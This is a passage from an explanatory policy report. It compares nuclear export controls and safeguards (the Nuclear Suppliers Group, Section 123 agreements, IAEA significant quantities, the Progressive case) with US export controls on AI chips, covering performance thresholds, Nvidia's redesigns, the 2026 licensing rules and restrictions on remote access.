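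India's nuclear test in 1974 exposed a weakness in this arrangement. India had never joined the treaty, and it made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven supplier countries began meeting in London, including France, which had not joined the treaty either. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978 and now has 48 member governments. Until 1992, a country could let inspectors into a reactor it had imported while running an uninspected programme elsewhere. That year the members agreed to sell trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

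The group wrote the second part of its guidelines after inspectors discovered, following the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq, a treaty member, had bought industrial equipment that was not on the trigger list and used it to build items that were on the list. The second part covers such dual-use equipment. Since 2004 the guidelines have also included a "catch-all" provision, under which members control even unlisted goods if the buyer may intend them for a nuclear weapons programme.

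The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines do not legally bind its members. Governments adopt them by consensus and carry them out through their own laws (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Each government decides on the licence applications it receives, and the group has no mechanism for limiting supply.

### Reactor fuel for a Dutch university

An American company that wants to sell reactor fuel abroad can apply for a licence only after the U.S. government has an agreement with the buyer's government. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act (U.S. Code, *Title 42*) requires this agreement and lists nine guarantees it must contain. A non-nuclear-weapon state must accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. It must also promise to keep the material physically secure, not to use it for explosives or any other military purpose, and not to pass it on without American consent.

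The State Department negotiates the agreement and writes an assessment of the proliferation risk, with a classified annex. The president must then determine in writing that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk to security. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review it. An agreement that meets all nine requirements takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, which in practice requires enough votes to override a veto. If the president has waived one of the requirements, the agreement takes effect only if Congress votes for it.

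The United States has agreements of this kind with both Russia and China. Congress approved the first agreement with China in 1985 but barred licences until the president certified that China would use the exports peacefully, which Bill Clinton did only in 1998. The present agreement with China runs until 2045. Kerr and Nikitin stress that an agreement permits trade but does not guarantee it, and the Energy Department tightened its policy on technology transfers to China in 2018. Even so, the nuclear rules are not a general ban on selling to rivals. Treating chips like reactor fuel could therefore mean selling them to China under inspection.

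Once an agreement is in place, the exporter applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The State Department tells the Commission whether the executive branch thinks the export would be "inimical to the common defense and security". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Commission must refuse the licence if the executive branch does not recommend approval. If the executive branch does recommend approval, the Commission must still find that the export meets the legal criteria, which largely repeat the guarantees in the agreement. If the Commission cannot make that finding, the application goes to the president, who can override the Commission, subject to another period of review in Congress.

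The resulting licences are narrow. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed TN Americas, a nuclear transport company, to export fuel for the research reactor at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. The licence permits a total of 50 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 19.95 percent, and expires at the end of 2031. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or more. The fuel could therefore contain at most about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 in total, and a bomb-maker would have to enrich the uranium further.

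After the fuel arrives, the operator keeps accounts of the material, and inspectors verify them by counting fuel assemblies, measuring samples, checking seals and reviewing camera footage. Inspectors also look for deception. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes operators replacing missing fuel with dummy assemblies, or borrowing material from another site until the inspectors leave.

The United States keeps some rights over the fuel even after the reactor has used it. Some of the uranium in a working reactor turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. Under Section 123, the buyer needs American approval to reprocess the fuel or any material produced with it. The safeguards last as long as the buyer controls the material, even if the agreement ends. If a non-nuclear-weapon state tests a nuclear device or abandons its safeguards agreement, the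 United States can demand everything back. A government that had just tested a bomb probably would not comply, but the test would also end American supplies unless the president waived the cut-off.

American approval for reprocessing can be narrow or broad. In 1978 Japan had to ask before sending spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, and it made similar requests for a decade. A revised agreement in 1988 gave it thirty years of advance consent for shipments to Europe. India received consent to reprocess at home, on condition that it build a new national facility under IAEA safeguards. When a reprocessing plant is relatively new, American officials must give most weight to whether they would learn of any diverted material well before the country could turn it into a bomb.

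### A vacuum pump for a factory

The same exporter might sell a large vacuum pump to a factory that coats glass. Enrichment plants also need vacuum pumps, and how governments treat a pump depends on its design. A pump that can withstand uranium hexafluoride, the corrosive gas that enrichment plants process, is on the trigger list with reactors and fuel. An ordinary industrial pump is on the dual-use list only if its inlet is at least 380 millimetres across, it moves at least 15 cubic metres of gas a second and it can produce a vacuum better than 13.3 millipascals. If it misses any of these thresholds, the catch-all provision may still apply.

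An exporter of a listed industrial pump applies to BIS and does not need a Section 123 agreement. Congress does not vote on the export, and IAEA inspectors do not visit the factory to check on the pump. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) explains that the dual-use guidelines set criteria for judging the risk of misuse, while the guidelines for nuclear material and reactors set conditions of supply. Officials therefore study the buyer, asking for a written statement of where and how it will use the pump and an assurance that neither the pump nor any copy of it will help to make a nuclear explosive.

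A buyer refused by one country may try another, so members of the group tell each other about the sales they refuse and consult before approving a sale that another member has turned down. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls this the "no undercut" policy. It works only if the other possible suppliers belong to the group and take one another's refusals seriously.

Control of the pump depends mostly on what officials can learn before the sale, because nobody routinely counts pumps afterwards. American law now treats AI chips much more like the pump than the fuel, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the NPT.

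### Significant quantities

A chain reaction cannot sustain itself below a certain mass of fissile material, so a bomb-maker has to obtain a minimum amount. That amount depends on the material and the designer's skill. For planning, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which it defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for material lost during manufacture.

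Exports smaller than a significant quantity can still require a licence. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Small HEU shipment licensed for South Korea's Kijang reactor* (2025), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a licence in December 2025 for 4.62 grams of highly enriched uranium, less than one five-thousandth of a significant quantity. The uranium is in instruments that measure radiation inside a research reactor.

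The IAEA uses the figure to help decide how much to inspect and how often. Inspectors aim to establish whether anyone has diverted a significant quantity from a facility over an accounting period. They also need to detect a diversion in time, so the IAEA estimates how long a state with everything else ready would take to turn each material into metal bomb components. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal would take 7 to 10 days, while low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months. Stores of separated plutonium therefore need far more frequent visits than stores of fresh power-reactor fuel.

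These numbers are open to dispute. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, advisers proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them on that basis. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb, and points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

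A plant that separates 2 kilograms of plutonium a month would take four months to produce 8 kilograms but only two to produce the American figure of 4, so adopting that figure would roughly double the inspections. Moore says this would have a huge effect on the budget of an agency already short of money, which makes any change politically difficult. The significant quantity therefore partly reflects how much inspection governments will pay for, and a state might divert enough material for one weapon without exceeding it.

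American export law instead uses quantity to decide how senior the reviewers must be. Under the licensing rules reproduced by FindLaw, the members of the Commission must personally review any export of a reactor, and any export of more than 5 "effective kilograms" of highly enriched uranium, plutonium or uranium-233. For highly enriched uranium, the number of effective kilograms is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The threshold is therefore 5.8 kilograms for uranium enriched to 93 percent (5 ÷ 0.93²) and 125 kilograms for uranium enriched to 20 percent (5 ÷ 0.2²). A kilogram of the 93 percent material counts more than twenty times as much because a bomb-maker has much less work left to do.

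### Controlling nuclear knowledge

Nuclear knowledge is harder to count than plutonium, but American law controls some of it very strictly. The Atomic Energy Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of material that can fuel them, and the use of that material to generate energy, except what the government has declassified. A company cannot send Restricted Data to another country unless a nuclear cooperation agreement permits it.

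Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most official secrets become secret when an official classifies them. This doctrine, which lawyers call "born secret", applies even if a private citizen works out the information without government help. It goes much further than the dual-use rules, which do not restrict published information.

The government tested the doctrine in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to classified documents and relied on public sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data anyway and asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop its publication. Judge Robert Warren agreed, although American courts almost never let the government block an article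 before publication. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one faster.

The magazine appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, that described much of the same design. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No higher court decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. The affair showed how hard it is to contain an idea that several outsiders can piece together from public material. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb from the article, which supports Warren's point about industry and suggests that controlling materials matters more than controlling this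 kind of knowledge.

A separate set of rules, Part 810, covers unclassified technical assistance. An American engineer who trains the staff of a foreign reactor, or a company that shares a reactor design, needs authorisation from the Secretary of Energy. The secretary must get the State Department's agreement and consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Commerce and Defense Departments, as well as the Director of National Intelligence if the recipient is in China or Russia. The rules authorise much of this work in advance for a list of friendly destinations. A country does not need a Section 123 agreement to receive this assistance, though having one counts in its favour.

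### The regime's record

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

Export controls are only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Many countries never wanted a bomb, and others, such as West Germany and Japan, could rely on American protection. The United States also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Controls on materials probably helped by making a bomb slower and more expensive to build, which left more time for this kind of pressure, but nobody can know how many more countries would have built one without them.

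Pakistan got around the controls by buying parts. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had worked for a contractor to a European enrichment company, took centrifuge designs home from the Netherlands. Pakistan then bought components from European firms, including many components that were not on the control lists at the time, and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's emergence as a supplier outside all of the supplier groups was the most serious failure of the export controls.

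North Korea was a member of the NPT. Its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The inspections detected the problem but could not force North Korea to fix it. The NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. UN Security Council resolutions now prohibit supplying North Korea with anything on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists.

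In 2008 the group made an exception for India, allowing its members to sell nuclear goods to India's civilian facilities although India had never joined the NPT and kept its weapons. In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, put the civilian ones under safeguards and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. The exception brought more reactors under inspection, but it also gave India much of what other countries had received for giving up nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA found no diversion of the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan. The safeguards agreements with these countries cover only specified items, so the finding does not apply to their weapons programmes.

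Countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) expected something in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Article VI commits all members to negotiate towards disarmament, and many complain that the nuclear powers have done little about it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says its members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected programmes. This is the suppliers' own account, and the group acknowledges that outsiders have accused it of trying to deprive them of nuclear technology.

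Suppliers also disagree about how much restraint to demand. American law does not require a partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, but the United Arab Emirates did so in its 2009 agreement, which the Obama administration presented as a possible model for the region. Earlier administrations told Saudi Arabia that an agreement would depend on accepting stricter inspections or giving up these technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* reports that, according to some observers, the Trump administration is reconsidering those requirements.

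## Deciding whether a chip may be exported

American officials use measured thresholds to decide which AI chips to put on the export control list, as they do for vacuum pumps, but the thresholds for chips have been far less stable. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below them, and BIS has then rewritten the rules.

### Measuring the chip

The entry for AI chips on the Commerce Control List is 3A090, and an exporter first needs to know the chip's total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines it as follows:

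TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. An exporter can therefore usually calculate TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations per second listed on the maker's data sheet by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. This puts fast, low-precision arithmetic and slower, higher-precision arithmetic on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

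BIS counts only a chip's ordinary, "dense" speed, but data sheets often advertise a figure twice as high. Many AI chips can reach this doubled speed by skipping multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a regular pattern. Nvidia lists its H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is the doubled figure. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* confirms that the dense figure is 1,979 trillion, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. An exporter who used the advertised figure would get about 31,700 and wrongly conclude that the chip was too powerful for the more lenient review that BIS introduced in January 2026.

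The second measurement is performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon. The H200's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.

| Part of the entry | A data-centre chip falls under it if |
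|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP is at least 4,800, **or** TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92, **or** TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

These thresholds date from October 2023. The November 2026 rule changed which sales need a licence, but Morrison Foerster's list of changes includes no new thresholds for chips. The H200 far exceeds the 3A090.a thresholds on both measures.

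BIS created 3A090.b for weaker chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter could send these to China without a licence after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for objections, provided the buyer was not military. The entry does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 unless they are designed or marketed for data centres, so most gaming graphics cards are exempt. The word "marketed" is a weak point because it makes a chip's legal status depend partly on how the seller describes it. In 2023, BIS asked the public for a more specific definition.

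A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs may not know how fast a finished chip will run. In 2024 analysts found silicon from TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei had been on the Entity List for five years. TSMC had made it for a different Chinese designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Factories must now presume that certain advanced logic chips are 3A090.a chips for data centres unless they can establish otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption when BIS has not approved or authorised the designer.

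### Finding out who the buyer is

Once the Californian company knows that its rack contains 3A090.a chips, it checks the destination. It needs a licence to export to Country Group D:5, which includes China, to Macau, and to two other groups that include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some close partners. On 19 November 2026 BIS added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt in these five countries, but the exporter must report the sale.

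The buyer's ultimate parent company matters as much as its address. In 2023 BIS said that Chinese companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, so it extended the licence requirement to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company therefore counts as Chinese even if its data centre is in Brazil. The worldwide licensing rule of January 2025 moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, companies were unsure whether the requirement still applied. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reported in June that BIS had confirmed it did.

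The exporter then checks who will use the chips and for what. Besides the Entity List, separate rules cover military and intelligence users and work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Another rule covers supercomputers in China and other D:5 countries, and it can apply to chips below the 3A090 thresholds. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or twice as many at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, about half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so about 1,500 of them would reach the 64-bit threshold. That is a small AI data centre by present standards, and BIS asked in 2023 whether ordinary commercial data centres would increasingly meet the definition.

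The last step is to find the review policy. The treatment of an H200 depends on who owns the data centre, where it is and where the chip is shipped from. An American cloud company can put the chip in its own Malaysian data centre without a licence, so long as it does not rent too much of the computing power to Chinese companies. A Malaysian company needs a licence. If a Chinese company owns the Malaysian data centre, BIS presumes denial. If the same Chinese company wants the chip in Shanghai, BIS may consider the application case by case when the exporter ships it from the United States, but presumes denial when it is shipped from Malaysia. BIS is thus more open to sending an H200 from the United States to Shanghai than to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia, which is hard to explain as a judgement about where the chip would do more harm.

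### Redesigns and new rules

The rule BIS issued in October 2022 restricted a chip only if its processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed matters because chips in a large training run have to wait for data from one another when connections are slow. Nvidia's A100 met both criteria, with a processing performance of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. For Chinese customers, Nvidia made the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but had a connection speed of 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's later H800 had more than three times the processing performance threshold, but it was also legal because of its slower connection.

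BIS concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable" training capability. In October 2023 it dropped the test of connection speed, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own. It also added performance density, because a buyer might otherwise replace each forbidden chip with several small ones. If a designer divides a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres into three equal chips, each has a TPP of only 2,000, but its density is still 7.5, so it falls under 3A090.a. To take one of these chips out of 3A090 altogether, the designer would have to spread its circuits over more than 625 square millimetres, and the buyer would need more than twice as much expensive silicon for the same computing power.

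Nvidia accepted that waste when it designed the H20. The chip's processor is as large as the H100's, but Nvidia limited its TPP to 2,368, which gave it a density of about 2.9. These figures are just below 2,400 and 3.2, so the H20 met neither condition for 3A090.b. Nvidia did not cut the chip's memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. The H20 reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 with a letter to Nvidia that also covered any chip matching the H20's memory or connection speed. It left the published thresholds unchanged.

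The other workaround was to buy through third countries. In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* describes the rule's country tiers and its special programmes for approved data-centre operators. The United States and eighteen close allies were in the top tier and faced few limits. China and other embargoed countries were in the bottom tier. Most of the world, including India, Switzerland and Poland, was in between, with a general limit for each country of 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. The rule also contained the first American control on model weights.

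The limits made diversion harder, since a country with 50,000 chips has fewer that could be diverted than one with a million, but they also restricted friendly governments that had done nothing wrong. The law firm Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and American allies. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. Two days before then, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule. The law firm Pillsbury notes that companies then had to judge the risks for themselves, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release was a "rule". BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule only in November 2026, eighteen months after it stopped enforcing it. It kept one important part, which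 applies US rules to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination.

### The January 2026 rule

The earlier revisions had all closed gaps in the controls, or tried to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) deliberately relaxed the controls. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter ships them from the United States to a user in China or Macau and meets a series of conditions. The H200 stayed on the control list and still needed a licence.

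The H200 passes easily, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as another example, only just passes. It performs about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 20,900, and has a bandwidth of 6,000. Officials seem to have set the limits to fit these two products, rather than basing them on an estimate of what would be dangerous. Nvidia's newer B200 fails both tests. It performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 36,000, and has a bandwidth of about 8,000. Its sale to China therefore still faces a presumption of denial.

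An exporter who wants case-by-case review must certify the following:

- **US supply.** The sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States for the exporter's advanced chips.
- **Factory capacity.** Making the chips for China will not take capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- **Volume.** Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of shipments to US customers.
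- **Customer screening.** The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and the buyer has procedures to keep forbidden users from reaching them over a network. The exporter must name the intended remote customers from China and seven other places. A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.
- **Physical security.** The exporter has described how the buyer will protect the chips.
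- **Independent testing.** An American laboratory with no stake in the sale will confirm the specifications of every shipment before it leaves the United States, though it may test only a sample of the chips.

If Nvidia has shipped 800,000 H200s to American customers since the chip went on sale, it could send up to half that number, 400,000, to China and Macau in total. BIS describes the cap in its introduction as a share of units shipped, but the text of the regulation counts aggregate TPP. Both methods give the same answer if every unit is the same model. In this example, American customers have received about 12.7 billion TPP, and half of that, 6.3 billion, equals 400,000 chips at 15,832 TPP each. The cap rises whenever Nvidia sells more in the United States, so it limits China's share of each product to a third of the two countries' combined purchases but sets no fixed limit on how much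 computing power China can buy.

The cap also excludes some weaker chips. Because it is half of a model's US sales, a model that nobody has sold in the United States has a cap of zero. A chip designed specifically to be less useful to China therefore cannot qualify, even though the more powerful H200 can. Tom's Hardware points out that the rule disadvantages smaller manufacturers and models made only for China, while benefiting Nvidia and AMD.

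The first three conditions mainly protect American buyers from shortages. BIS also gives them the security purpose of preventing China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. That is a reasonable aim for a policy of staying ahead, but the conditions would do little to stop a smaller number of chips from reaching a weapons laboratory. Stopping those chips depends on customer screening, for which the buyer supplies much of the information. The testing laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200 but cannot determine who will use it later. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate", which leaves open how often officials will visit a Chinese data centre and what they could see there.

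Companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, such as Alibaba and Tencent, could still receive licences because the screening uses BIS's own definition of a military end user. Companies on the Pentagon's list do not automatically meet that definition.

### Licences and actual sales

Many of the nearly 880,000 H200-class chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 never reached China. Chinese companies also needed their own government's permission to import them, and Beijing was trying to help domestic chipmakers by discouraging these purchases. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers had American licences but deliveries were still negligible.

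The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so this restriction did not keep the chips out of what US officials regard as Chinese hands. At the end of August, Stan (2026) noted in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China.

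Nvidia did better than its forecast. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or roughly 9 percent of the number BIS had approved by May. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

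At the start of December 2026, American policy still allowed H200 sales to China, but Nvidia was not making them. The 50 percent cap probably never came close to limiting the trade. For most of the year, Beijing's import policy held back deliveries more than Washington's export policy did, so the small number of chips delivered is poor evidence that the American conditions were strict.

### What the thresholds miss

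With a numerical threshold, an exporter can work out whether a chip exceeds it before signing a contract, a laboratory can check the result, and officials do not have to guess anyone's intentions. But TPP measures only how fast a chip can do arithmetic under ideal conditions, and a chip's usefulness also depends on other things.

Memory is the clearest example. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but SemiAnalysis puts the H200's memory at 76 percent larger and 43 percent faster. To produce each word of an answer, a chip running a language model must read huge numbers of weights from memory, and its arithmetic units often sit idle while they wait. Nvidia advertises the H200 as 1.9 times as fast as the H100 at running Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The comparison favours the H200, which handled 32 requests at once while the H100 handled only eight, but the H200's larger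 memory is what makes bigger batches practical. Two chips that BIS's main formula rates as equal can therefore differ almost twofold in speed on a common job. The January 2026 rule corrects some of this by limiting memory bandwidth, but it doesn't limit the amount of memory, which exporters only have to report.

The thresholds also apply to each chip separately, while the danger that officials describe comes from large clusters. Seven H20s have slightly more processing performance than one H200 and almost six times its memory bandwidth. Connecting them takes more equipment and electricity and loses some speed, but a wealthy buyer may accept that. In 2023, BIS asked for ideas on exempting chips that could not work in large clusters. Its example was a group of up to 256 AI chips that used cryptographic signatures to identify one another. The chips could exchange no more than one gigabyte a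 second with anything outside the group, whereas an H200 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips. A hospital could have used such a group for small or medium-sized models, but nobody could easily have combined thousands of the chips to train a very large one. This limit would have addressed the officials' concern much more directly, if engineers could have made it hard to remove. The January 2026 rule relies on per-chip limits instead.

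A threshold also becomes less accurate over time, because better training methods let developers get more from the same chip without changing its TPP. Officials who want to cap a buyer's AI capability at a given level would have to keep lowering the limit. Those who only want to preserve a lead could return to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected. Officials therefore need to decide which goal the control serves before they set the number.

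### Chipmaking machines and memory

Limits on chip sales would matter much less if China could make equally good chips in large numbers, so the United States also controls what a chip factory needs. Since October 2022, BIS has required licences for equipment going to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, including logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and newer. American citizens also need permission to support such factories, even with equipment that is not American. BIS counts servicing as support, including inspection, testing, calibration and repair. This matters because chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China, and its 2023 rules also restricted some machines of the older kind, which Chinese factories had used to make advanced chips more slowly and at greater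 cost.

In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and give an H200 its speed. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. The test is again a density, and a stack needs a licence if it can transfer more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area. A stack of the type used in the H100 transfers about 7. Without access to such memory, a Chinese designer's good processor would still score well on TPP but would be idle much of the time because data reached it too slowly.

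## Controlling rented computing power and diverted chips

A licence requirement on shipments controls where a chip is first sent. Once the chip is in a Malaysian data centre, a company in Shanghai might rent it over a network, or the Malaysian buyer might resell it to someone who could not have bought it directly. Such resale, a form of diversion, was always illegal but is hard to detect. Renting was legal for years because BIS had told companies it was.

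### Why renting was legal

Under export law, an export requires something to move, whether a chip, a program or knowledge. A customer who rents computing power sends data and instructions to a data centre and gets results back, while the hardware stays where it is. BIS's opinions from 2009 onwards therefore left renting outside the EAR. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS took a similar view of software on American servers. Use by foreigners was not an export as long as they could not download the software and received no code or controlled technology.

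That reasoning made sense when most customers rented computers to run websites and keep accounts, but it fits AI training poorly. A developer who rents 10,000 chips for three months can download the finished model and no longer needs the hardware.

Renting also became more attractive as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it harder for Chinese-owned companies abroad to buy advanced chips. These companies had needed a licence since 2023, and the BIS *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reaffirmed that requirement on 31 May. A Shanghai company could not equip its Malaysian subsidiary with H200s without BIS's approval, but the subsidiary could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

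### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask.

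"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 757 H200s, or 333 of the newer B200s. Each H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 757 of them would need more than four years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, even without losses. A Chinese customer just under the limit could train a small model or run a finished one for many users, but could not train a leading model on those chips in a useful time.

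According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. This fits the concern about training, since chips at unconnected sites cannot exchange results fast enough for a large run. A finished model, however, can run at unconnected sites because each copy can answer its own users independently. The threshold is therefore better suited to limiting large training runs than how widely a Chinese company can offer a model it already has.

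It is less obvious how an operator should count several small customers, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H200s in the same building, none comes near the limit but together they exceed it, so a cautious operator will add them up.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that pick products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because it does not think they pose the same threat. However, chips that train a recommender can also train a language model. An operator who relies on the exemption must either trust the customer's description of its work or monitor that work closely, which customers with trade secrets will resist.

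A company that can neither buy nor rent a good chip might design one and pay a foreign factory to make it, so the rule also tightens the presumption that such chips are controlled AI chips. Factories could previously overcome this presumption in several ways, such as having an approved packaging company attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The options that remain depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based, so BIS will decide on more designs that factories and their contractors could previously have settled themselves.

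### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese-owned customer

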